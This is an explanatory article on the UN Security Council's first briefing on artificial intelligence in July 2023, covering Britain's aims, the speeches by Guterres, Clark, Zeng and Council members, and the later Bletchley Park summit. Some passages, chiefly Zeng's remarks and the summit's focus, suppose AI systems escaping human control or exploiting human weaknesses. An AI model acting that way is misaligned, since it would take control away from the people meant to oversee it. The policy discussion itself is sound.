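# The UN Security Council's first debate on artificial intelligence, chaired by James Cleverly on 18 July 2023

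## How artificial intelligence came before the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) in New York on 18 July 2023. James Cleverly, then the British Foreign Secretary, chaired the meeting because Britain held the Council's presidency that month. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and two outside experts spoke first. The Council's fifteen members then each gave their views on AI, which most of the public had come to know only in the previous eight months, through the chatbot ChatGPT. Cleverly argued that AI was already relevant to the Council's work, and told members about a summit on AI safety that Britain would host in the autumn. Some members doubted whether the Council should be discussing AI. The Council did not vote on anything, and no vote had been planned.

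### What a Council president can and cannot do

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Council's weight comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it (the veto).

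The presidency passes from member to member each month, in the English alphabetical order of their names. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) explains that the president calls meetings, approves the provisional agenda and gives speakers the floor. Presidents also usually add a few events they choose to the month's programme. The other fourteen members must agree to the programme, but September 2018 and February 2019 began without one because members disagreed about meetings on Nicaragua and Kosovo.

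A Council president can put a subject before the Council but cannot commit it to anything. Even a "presidential statement" requires consensus among all the members. A press statement also needs every member's agreement, and it does not count as a decision.

Britain chose to hold the AI meeting as a briefing, in which invited speakers address the Council and members follow with their own statements. When the Council means to adopt something, it meets to vote on a draft resolution or approve a presidential statement, normally after its members have negotiated the wording. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a monthly forecast published on 2 July, said that "No outcome is anticipated." The format was convenient for Britain, which was due to confront Russia over Ukraine in the same chamber the day before, because a briefing involved no draft that Russia could veto. It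 also meant that nothing said at the meeting would bind any government.

### Britain's campaign

The meeting was part of a larger British effort that had begun that spring. On 29 March 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper (a statement of intended policy) called "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* reported that Britain, unlike the European Union, planned neither new legislation on AI nor a new regulator. Each industry's existing rules were to cover its use of AI, guided by five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and get redress.

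In April, the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the body that had procured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Foundation models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of data that can do many different tasks; the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example. Safety was among the taskforce's original aims, but the announcement gave at least as much space to industrial ones, including "sovereign" national capability, pilots in public services within six months and a competitive position for Britain. The emphasis shifted towards safety when the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put "vital AI safety research" first in its description of the job. By the day of the Council meeting,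 ministers were describing safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus.

Sunak announced that summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. In May he had received the chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, in Downing Street. The week before the announcement, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity in ways comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons, and the UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited their warning as background. The summit was to consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), and how countries could reduce them together. In the same press release, the government promised that the Foreign Secretary would convene the first Security Council briefing on AI in July. It had therefore planned the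 Council meeting almost six weeks ahead, as a step towards a summit that Britain would host and control.

The government was open about its commercial interest in AI. Sunak's announcement included figures for the British AI sector (£3.7 billion a year and 50,000 jobs), news of London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a claim that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster. At the UN, British diplomats framed the case as one for cooperation. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador, said in an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* that Britain wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how countries could promote its safe use together. He presented AI as the forward-looking half of a presidency whose other main subject was the war in Ukraine.

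### In what sense it was the first

Council members had discussed technology before, and some had discussed AI, but the meeting on 18 July 2023 was the Council's first formal meeting solely on AI.

The Council had already held three formal meetings on related subjects, debating cybersecurity on 29 June 2021, technology in peacekeeping on 18 August 2021, and technology and security on 23 May 2022. AI came up in some of them.

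The nearer precedent is the Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that any Council member can call without the agreement of the rest. It is not an official meeting of the Council and leaves no written record. It is named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who in 1992 wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest's account of the violence in Bosnia. He found no official format that allowed the priest to attend, so he invited them all to coffee in the delegates' lounge. Members used the format to discuss cyber threats at least five times between 2016 and 2020, with Senegal and Spain, Ukraine, Estonia and Indonesia among the hosts.

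On 17 May 2021 China, together with Kenya and Mexico, held an informal Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies and international peace and security. The organisers' paper listed AI first among four categories, ahead of digital technology, biotechnology and new materials. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), the organisers asked how the Council could use such technologies in peacekeeping and counter-terrorism, how to prevent their abuse, and how to narrow the technological gap between countries. Britain asked the first two questions again in 2023. In July 2023 China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, reminded the Council that the 2021 meeting had brought technologies such as AI to its attention for the first time. Zhang had a fair point, but Britain's claim to have held the first debate on AI rests on the 2023 meeting being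 formal and devoted to AI alone.

This was all informal because states had traditionally held their formal discussions of information technology in the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Just before the British meeting, in a preview also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Security Council Report expected members to disagree over whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI.

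### The concept note

Before such a meeting, the presidency circulates a concept note, a short paper that sets out the theme and the questions it wants members to answer. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, sent Britain's note with a letter, and the UN issued it on 17 July, the day before the meeting. Woodward (2023) began *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* by describing how developers had moved from AI built for one task to models that can handle a wide range of tasks in text, images and speech.

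The paper begins with the opportunities. AI might monitor a ceasefire in real time and flag breaches, make mine clearance more accurate, help check compliance with sanctions, or let a mediator consult large numbers of people at once in their own dialects. One example, Project Jetson, was already running. The UN refugee agency uses it to try to forecast where people will have to flee, so that aid can arrive earlier.

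Woodward gave the gravest risk one sentence, writing that many leading experts had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity. She did not name the experts or describe how this might happen. The other risks she listed involved systems that existed or were close: help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military use that would change how wars are fought, and AI systems that an attacker could hijack. She gave disinformation the most space and supported it with the list's only figure. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their missions and threatened their safety. This connects the subject to the Council's daily work, though the survey dates from the year ChatGPT appeared and measured disinformation in general rather than disinformation produced by AI.

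What, then, was the Council supposed to do? Woodward suggested that members could give experts a platform, affirm the importance of international cooperation, and take account of AI in "relevant mandates and resolutions". Only the last of these would have used the Council's actual powers. The paper closed with three guiding questions:

- How can Council members promote safe and responsible AI in the service of peace, while still seizing its benefits for development?
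- How can AI strengthen the UN's own tools for peace and security, and what protection might peace operations need against its effects?
- How can the Council get better at spotting and preventing the danger that AI makes conflicts worse?

All three questions begin with "how". None of them was about whether the Council should be dealing with AI, the issue on which members would disagree most sharply.

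### The morning of 18 July

According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the meeting ran from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m., ending about forty-five minutes later than the British government had planned. The Council met in New York. Arab News' *UN Security council warns of 'very serious consequences'* (2023) places the meeting "in London", an error that may come from the article's London dateline.

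Guterres spoke first and backed creating a UN body to govern AI. The experts followed, and then Cleverly, who spoke for Britain rather than as president. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates, which had sent junior ministers, came next. Then China, the United States, Brazil, Switzerland, Ghana, France, Ecuador, Malta, Gabon, Albania and Russia spoke, in that order.

Cleverly did not preside to the end. The record lists both him and Woodward as president but does not show when she replaced him. The speaker for the Emirates still thanked "Mr. President", while Albania's ambassador, who spoke second to last, addressed "Madam President". Woodward was therefore almost certainly presiding when Russia gave the most hostile speech of the morning.

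### Clark and Zeng

The two experts who came were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK Government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation* noted that Zeng also co-directed a joint Chinese and British centre for AI ethics. Britain had first expected two other experts, and at the start of July the names in circulation were Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures.

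Clark's main message was that governments cannot leave the development of AI to companies alone. A decade earlier, researchers at DeepMind had taught a system to play old computer games; by 2023 the same techniques could beat military pilots in simulated combat and stabilise the plasma in a fusion reactor. He argued that only private firms had the computers, data and capital to build such systems, so they would continue to decide how the systems developed. Clark saw two dangers in this. The systems could be misused, since one that helps a biologist may also help someone make a biological weapon. They were also unpredictable, because developers did not understand their own products, as if they were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion", and faults might show only after release. Clark asked the diplomats to picture AI as a kind of human labour that anyone with money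 can buy, that works at the speed of a computer, that gets cheaper every year and that gives political influence to whoever sells it.

He then said that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without them, a government has to take a company's word for what its product can do and cannot hold the company to account. He argued that sensible regulation therefore starts with the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw, and that regulation will fail if it starts with "grand policy ideas" and no measurements. He warned that without investment in testing, the companies might capture their regulators.

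Clark's remarks about companies carry some weight because he founded one. But testing is a form of oversight that a leading developer can easily accept, and it leaves some of the questions in his speech unanswered. He had asked who should have access to artificial experts and which kinds nobody should be allowed to create. If an evaluation shows that a model can help design a pathogen, somebody with authority must still decide what to do about it. Clark did not say who that should be, and he did not mention the Security Council or the UN in his briefing.

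Zeng told the Council that current AI processes information without understanding anything, so nobody should trust it as a responsible agent or let it make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between states. He objected to chatbots that write "I think", because there is no "I" in them. He said humans must keep real control of all weapons that use AI, which an operator overwhelmed with information does not have. He also said people should always make the decisions about nuclear weapons.

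Zeng then went further than Clark, saying that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Although he had just called existing systems unintelligent tools, he argued that their lack of understanding is itself the danger, because an AI might exploit human weaknesses without knowing "what we mean by humans, death and life". In the long term, he worried that humanity had given a superintelligent system no practical reason to protect it, and that finding one might take decades. He gave little argument for either claim and did not estimate how likely either outcome was.

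He also proposed a working group on AI for peace and security, where experts might agree more easily than diplomats. The Council could have set this up by itself, since the Charter allows it to create subsidiary bodies, and it already had working groups on peacekeeping and on children in armed conflict. But those groups consist of the same fifteen states as the Council, so a group on that model would have had the same disagreements among diplomats. No member took up the idea in its speech, though China came closest by suggesting that the Council study the use of AI in conflicts.

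## Cleverly's case for international action

Speaking for Britain after Zeng, Cleverly argued that AI would bring immense benefits but would also disturb international security, so governments had to agree on how to govern it. The British government put the speech, which was under 600 words, online the same day under the title *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*.

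### From benefits to global rules

Cleverly began with AI's potential benefits. He said new medicines might be "just around the corner", economies might become far more productive, and AI could help countries adapt to climate change, fight corruption, improve education and reduce violent conflict. He qualified most of these claims with "may" or "could" and gave no examples. The benefits supported his case for regulating AI rather than banning it, since he wanted Britain's AI industry to keep growing.

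He then told members that they were there because "AI will affect the work of the Council", and gave five reasons. The first two concerned the balance between armed states. He said AI could "enhance or disrupt global strategic stability", the condition in which no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first. It also challenged assumptions about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it. Cleverly did not explain how. One possibility is that software that sifts huge amounts of sensor data might find the hidden weapons that nuclear deterrence relies on, such as missiles on submarines. Similar software might also help stability by exposing a false alarm before anyone reacts to it.

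His third reason was that AI raised "moral questions about accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield". The laws of war hold people responsible for unlawful killing, but it is hard to say who should be held responsible when a machine chose the target. States had already partly addressed this problem. In the meeting's verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Brazil's ambassador pointed out that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This guiding principle is not binding.

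Disinformation was the only area in which Cleverly said AI was already doing harm. He said there could "already be no doubt" that AI was changing the speed, scale and spread of disinformation, with "hugely harmful consequences for democracy ...". He gave no evidence for this, and the concept note contained none specific to AI.

Finally, Cleverly said that AI might help governments or other groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction, though it might also help to stop them. He gave no example, but Brazil's ambassador later cited reports that AI systems could devise new poisonous compounds in hours. Someone would still have to make the compound and deliver it as a weapon. Even so, this risk was Cleverly's best reason for involving the Council, which had already required every state, in resolution 1540 of 2004, to keep such weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups.

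He therefore concluded that global rules for such technologies were an urgent task, since "AI knows no borders". He gave this argument only one sentence, but more can be said for it. A country can regulate the companies on its own territory, but its people remain exposed to models that someone builds or copies elsewhere. Guterres had just told the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "while leaving very little trace". Strict rules may also drive developers to a more lenient country, and a government that fears this will regulate less than it would like to. Every government could then be better off if all of them accepted the same minimum. The task is urgent because once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no later agreement can withdraw the copies.

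But the need for common rules leaves open who should write them. Nine votes on the Council can bind 193 states, which is an advantage if speed matters most but a serious fault if the other states have to accept the rules as legitimate. Ghana and Brazil both preferred a wider forum. The claim that "AI knows no borders" is also only partly true, because although finished models travel easily, the companies, chips and data centres that produce the most capable ones are concentrated in a few countries. An agreement among those countries might achieve most of what Cleverly wanted, and they could reach it at a summit as well as in the Council.

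Cleverly named eight institutions and initiatives that Britain's approach would build on, and the Security Council was not among them. Four of the eight had neither China nor Russia as a member: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the Council of Europe.

### The four principles

Cleverly said that Britain's vision rested on "four irreducible principles": AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. These principles came from *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023), which Cleverly and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had presented to Parliament that March. The strategy also applied them to quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and telecoms.

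| Principle | Cleverly's version at the Council | The strategy's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open | AI should support freedom and democracy | Promote rules that favour innovation and liberty; reject uses of AI that support authoritarianism |
| Responsible | AI should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights | Build British values and democratic norms into international agreements |
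| Secure | AI should be safe and predictable by design, and safeguard property rights, privacy and national security | Work with trusted partners to safeguard intellectual property and protect British technology from hostile actors |
| Resilient | The public should trust AI, and critical systems need protection | Assess risks early and prepare a joint response with key allies |

The right-hand column describes a plan for competing with other states. One of the strategy's stated aims was to offer "a liberal alternative to authoritarianism". In his foreword, Cleverly wrote that authoritarian regimes wanted to harness technology "for their own ends", and that Britain would work with its allies so that "the free world" shaped global standards. Four months later, he kept the principles but left out the authoritarian regimes. He asked the Council, which included China and Russia, for "global unity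 on essential principles".

Of Cleverly's four principles, "secure" and "resilient" should cause little disagreement, at least in outline. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called safety "the bottom line" and wanted humans always to be able to press a pause button. "Responsible" is harder to agree on, because China and Russia accept human rights in UN documents but interpret them very differently from Britain. "Open", as Cleverly defined it, depends on a country's political system, because a one-party state cannot promise that its AI will support democracy in the British sense. Zhang also wanted each country to govern AI according to its "own national conditions".

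In November, China joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration endorses safety, privacy, human rights and "fundamental freedoms", but it does not use the word "democracy", and two passages allow countries to go by their "national circumstances". Britain and China could therefore agree, in general terms and without binding duties, on most of what Cleverly had asked for, provided Britain gave up the demand for democracy that he had put first. Russia did not take part, so it is not known whether it would have accepted the same terms.

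The white paper, published a week after the strategy, set out five principles for British regulators to apply. Cleverly's four principles were for other governments and left out fairness and redress.

### What Cleverly left out

Cleverly asked the Council to do nothing in particular. The concept note had at least suggested taking account of AI in mandates and resolutions, but he proposed no resolution, no new body and no second meeting. He closed with a line from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* about catching the tide at the flood. (In the play, Brutus uses it to urge an advance that ends in defeat.)

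Cleverly did not name autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Nine of the other fourteen members did, and China spoke of "autonomous machine killing". The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a campaigning charity, noticed the omission. According to its article *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023), Ambassador Woodward had told one of its staff earlier that month that Britain would look at two big concerns, "autonomous weapons and nuclear". Cleverly used neither term. The charity objected that he had touched only briefly on accountability in battle, and urged Britain to take the issue to the General Assembly that autumn because talks in Geneva had reached "a dead end".

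Guterres had just asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons by 2026, and by keeping to "moral questions" Cleverly avoided saying whether Britain agreed. His speech lasted only a few minutes, however, and his phrase "lethal decisions on the battlefield" arguably covers these weapons. UNA-UK also wanted the autumn summit to discuss them. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that military use was "not the main subject of discussion on either day". Britain and others instead welcomed a separate conference on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted that February.

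Cleverly also did not say whether AI might escape human control or cause human extinction. Guterres, Zeng and Mozambique's deputy minister all raised dangers on that scale, whereas Cleverly went no further than "the risks to humanity". His government's March strategy had already promised a proactive approach to "existential risks". In September the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, spoke explicitly about both dangers at the General Assembly. The Financial Times reported that he called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, and LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) reported that he promised a summit about the risk of "losing control of the machines".

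Perhaps Cleverly thought such talk would put off a Council in which some members doubted that AI belonged on the agenda. The prediction was also contested, and Zeng had just shown how weak it can sound without an argument. Still, leaving it out weakened Cleverly's case. If AI might endanger everyone and no state can contain it alone, that is a stronger reason for global rules than any he gave.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

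Cleverly repeated the summit aims that Sunak had announced in June and said that Britain planned to bring world leaders together "this autumn". He gave no date or venue, though Clark, who spoke before him, had assumed it would be in London. The government announced on 24 August, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, that the summit would take place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, where British codebreakers worked on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

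The summit's agenda had little in common with Cleverly's speech. The UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the focus to two kinds of risk from frontier AI. One was misuse, such as in biological or cyber attacks, which covers Cleverly's point about weapons of mass destruction. The other was loss of control, which he had not mentioned. The organisers left misinformation, the harm he had been most certain about, to other international bodies and national governments.

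#### Inviting China

Cleverly's largest personal contribution was to argue publicly for inviting China to the summit. When Sunak announced it in June, the UK Government had stressed the importance of "likeminded allies". On 30 August Cleverly visited Beijing, the most senior British minister to do so in five years. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary’s meetings with China’s Foreign Minister and Vice President, August 2023* (2023) lists disagreements over Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Taiwan and cyberattacks, but also agreement that AI risks needed global coordination. In mid-September, China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, added some pressure.

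Days later Cleverly confirmed the invitation. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quotes him as saying that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". This applies his July argument about borders to the choice of whom to invite. The argument is more convincing here because China was one of the few countries that could build advanced models, so an agreement without it would leave a large gap.

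Many in Cleverly's own party disagreed. The public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that the former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider. Sunak did not change his mind, but Britain did not fully include China. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on the first day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry said he also attended the senior meeting on the second day, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and China was missing from the group photograph.

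#### Who came and what they agreed

About 150 representatives attended, among them the US Vice President, Kamala Harris. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent among the confirmed organisations, along with Anthropic and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the employers of the two experts who had briefed the Council. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

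Eight of the fifteen countries on the Council in July were among the twenty-eight: Brazil, China, France, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia was absent. The Council's three African members, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, were also absent, though Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part.

In the declaration, these governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named "unintended issues of control" as one source. China and the United States both signed, acknowledging a danger that Cleverly had not discussed in New York. The governments made modest promises. They would identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop their own national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration is not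 a treaty, and it sets no technical standard, limit or penalty.

On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the leading companies agreed on a plan for testing. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, describes it as a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after release. The Chair's Summary uses more cautious wording, saying that governments would develop testing "depending on their circumstances" and companies would support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models. The plan was voluntary, but it matched Clark's main request to the Council in July fairly closely. Participants put off the harder proposals, such as making the companies' promises legally binding or presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, until later summits in South Korea and France.

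#### The institute and the report

Ian Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, one of two lasting institutions to come out of the Bletchley summit. It was the first of its kind, and it tested advanced models and researched their risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, to stress dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. Its access to unreleased models began with voluntary commitments that companies made at the summit, so despite its expertise it had no power to stop a release.

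The other was a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. By October 2024, the institute had become the model for a growing network of similar bodies in other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

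Britain set up both outside the UN. Under the plan agreed at Bletchley, the report's advisory panel would consist of representatives of the countries that took part. This left out Ghana, Gabon and Mozambique, which had all spoken in the Council in July.

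## How China, Russia and the other speakers answered

Britain set up its institute and scientific report outside the UN, but Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the Council for a UN body. The members who spoke after Cleverly were therefore responding to Guterres as well as to him. Nearly all of them wanted rules for AI, and they disagreed mainly about who should write them.

### Guterres's proposals

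In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and to run any monitoring system they agreed on. It would also lend experts to governments, which he thought knew far too little about the technology.

He named three models for this body, and they do very different jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets technical standards for air travel, which countries then write into their own laws. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews published research for governments and has no power over anyone. Guterres did not say which of these jobs mattered most. In June, as the Canadian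 broadcaster Global News reported, he had favoured an agency modelled on the nuclear one, while noting that only member states could create it. But inspection is probably the hardest job to copy, for a reason Guterres gave himself: AI tools leave little trace when they move, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. (They might count chips and data centres instead.)

No member explicitly endorsed a new body that morning, and Russia opposed one. Most speakers had presumably written their speeches before they heard Guterres. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of 2023.

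He also wanted governments to finish negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban weapons that operate with no human in control "and which cannot be used in compliance with" the laws of war. Read literally, the "and" would exempt a weapon that no human controls if an army could use it lawfully. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that welcomed the proposal, argues more simply that international law should prohibit any machine that can take lives without human involvement. Governments now look set to miss the deadline, because the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree in November 2026 on a mandate to negotiate a ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

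Guterres's last request was for agreement that humans must always control nuclear weapons. Brazil and Ecuador shared his worry about linking them to AI. None of the five permanent members, which all have nuclear weapons, mentioned them in their speeches.

### China's five points

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, backed a "central coordinating role" for the UN. He said many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, which committed China to nothing. He then made five points, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record:

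1. Ethics should come first. AI should serve people, and countries should build up norms and laws gradually, each in line with its own conditions.
2. AI must be safe and controllable. Governments need ways to spot risks early and to test systems throughout their life, and humankind must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments".
3. AI should be fair. Developing countries should have equal access to it and more say in decisions about it.
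4. Development should be open, with cooperation across borders and disciplines under the UN.
5. Countries should use AI peacefully, and should not use it to seek military dominance or to violate another country's sovereignty.

Zhang did not say who would hold the pause button. If each company or government has its own, a country that pauses may fall behind the others, while giving the UN the power to pause would require governments to give up some control over an industry that several of them regard as strategic. Zhang's first point, that every country may suit its rules to its own society, suggests that he did not want the UN to have this power. Under that approach, the UN can agree on general principles but can hardly tell a government how to treat its citizens. That would protect China's controls on online speech and would also suit Britain, which was leaving AI to its existing national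 regulators.

#### The "exclusive clubs"

Zhang spoke more sharply about fairness. In the UN's translation, he accused "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology to secure "technological hegemony". An English text of the same speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, has the singular "a certain developed country", which can only mean the United States.

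He did not name the policies, but his government had done so five months earlier in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), a Foreign Ministry paper published by China Daily. The paper criticizes American sanctions on the telecoms company Huawei, limits on exports of AI and other advanced technology, and pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chips and related equipment to China. The paper's "small blocs" are a "chips alliance" and a "clean network", an American plan to keep Chinese suppliers out of other countries' 5G networks.

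The most important of these policies for AI was a set of export controls announced on 7 October 2022. Developers train advanced models on large numbers of specialised chips, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, restricted China's ability to buy or make them. Sellers now needed a licence to supply China with the chips or much of the machinery that produces them. Officials would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories that made chips above a set level of sophistication. The rules also covered some products made outside the United States and limited what American citizens could do to help Chinese chip factories. The bureau justified the rules by saying that China used these chips for advanced weapons, including autonomous ones, and for watching its own citizens.

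Washington defended the October controls as a security measure, while Zhang called them an attempt at domination. His complaint had some force in a debate about global cooperation, because a country that cannot buy the chips AI depends on has less reason to trust the seller's rules for using AI. China was also missing from several of the bodies Cleverly had just praised. But Zhang presented the dispute as one between rich and poor countries, and the controls, which were aimed at China, do little to explain why Ghana or Mozambique lacks computing power. Mozambique's deputy minister, Manuel Gonçalves, gave the plainer explanation that data, electricity, skills and computers are unevenly spread around the world.

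Even so, China did not object to the Council discussing AI. Zhang suggested that the Council "could conduct in-depth studies" of how AI affects conflicts, and that it should add to the UN's tools for peace. He wanted the broader rules to come from a process open to every country.

### The American reply

Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the deputy US ambassador, did not mention chips. His main proposal was that every member state endorse a political declaration on the military use of AI, which the United States had drafted earlier that year. Under it, armed forces would use AI in line with applicable international law, keep it accountable to a human chain of command, and take steps to limit accidents and unintended bias.

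A political declaration is a public promise that no court can enforce. Governments can join one quickly, and a country that would refuse a treaty may accept it. But the declaration did not meet Guterres's request for a ban, because it is not binding and because a chain of command can be accountable for a weapon that picks its own targets. DeLaurentis neither accepted nor rejected that request.

He also said no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He did not name a country, though Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) put the line next to China's remarks in its opening sentence. The principle conflicts with Zhang's "national conditions" wherever a government considers censorship part of public order.

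DeLaurentis was more open than most speakers to Council action. He welcomed further talks there, including on "when and how to take action" if governments or armed groups misused AI, but did not say what kind of misuse would warrant action. The domestic measures he described were mostly guidance: a voluntary framework for managing risks, a set of principles called the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a meeting between President Biden and leading AI companies.

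### Brazil, Ghana and the General Assembly

Sérgio França Danese, Brazil's ambassador, began by reading a paragraph about AI's risks and opportunities, then said that ChatGPT had written all of it. He said the text contained "conceptual imprecisions" but showed how good such tools had become. He used the example to argue for humility, saying nobody could be sure "what it is that we do not know about AI".

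He then warned the Council not to "overly securitize" AI. To securitise a subject is to treat it mainly as a threat. Doing so gives defence ministries and the Council's permanent members more influence, makes secrecy easier to justify, and makes controls seem more natural than cooperation. Danese argued that AI, unlike other inventions with military uses, had developed mostly as a civilian technology. Its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses, so it was "premature" to view it mainly as a matter of peace and security. A farmer or a hospital in Brazil might then lose more from restrictive rules than the world gained in safety.

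Danese predicted "with certainty" that armies would adopt AI, called for rapid progress on rules for autonomous weapons, and was alarmed by reports of AI systems designing new pathogens. He proposed that the General Assembly hold the long-term discussion and that the Council stay ready to respond to particular incidents.

This fits the powers of the two bodies quite well, since the Council exists to deal with crises and the Assembly has the broader membership that general rules need. But a Council that waits for an incident may act too late, because it can prevent little once a dangerous model is on thousands of computers. The Assembly could act earlier, but it can only make recommendations on a matter like this.

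Ghana's speaker, Agyeman, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He said principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider membership had "an equal stake" in them and limits on AI would be hard to achieve without global agreement. He was most worried about autonomous weapons and pointed to the history of nuclear weapons, in which a state builds a new weapon to gain an advantage, its rivals build their own to cancel it, and nobody ends up safer. He therefore suggested that governments voluntarily tell each other about their military AI systems and policies, to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding starting a war. This was one of the more practical ideas of the morning, and it didn't require a treaty or a new institution.

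Agyeman also gave a rare example of AI already being used for peace. In Libya, the UN had used it to find out how people reacted to proposed policies. He said this had helped the peace, and cited the country's improved ranking in the 2022 Global Peace Index. The ranking is weak evidence, since many other things affect it.

### What the other nine asked for

The remaining nine members, not counting Russia and Britain, mostly wanted some form of international rules. They differed over how binding the rules should be, and several didn't propose a specific task for the Council.

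| Member | Request to governments | Task for the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Keep AI under human control and the rule of law, and involve outsiders in making the rules | Use AI to make its own work more efficient and open |
| Mozambique | Negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk appears | None in particular |
| United Arab Emirates | Agree on rules "before it is too late", but avoid rigid ones | None in particular |
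| Switzerland | Build a common framework with companies and researchers; prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons | Monitor AI, guided by the General Assembly's legal work |
| France | Develop a framework for autonomous weapons in the existing expert talks | None in particular |
| Ecuador | Adopt a legally binding framework for AI | Face the "robotization of conflicts" |
| Malta | Agree on common global standards; ban lethal autonomous weapons | Push for strong governance and watch for threats |
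| Gabon | Create UN rules with control mechanisms | None in particular |
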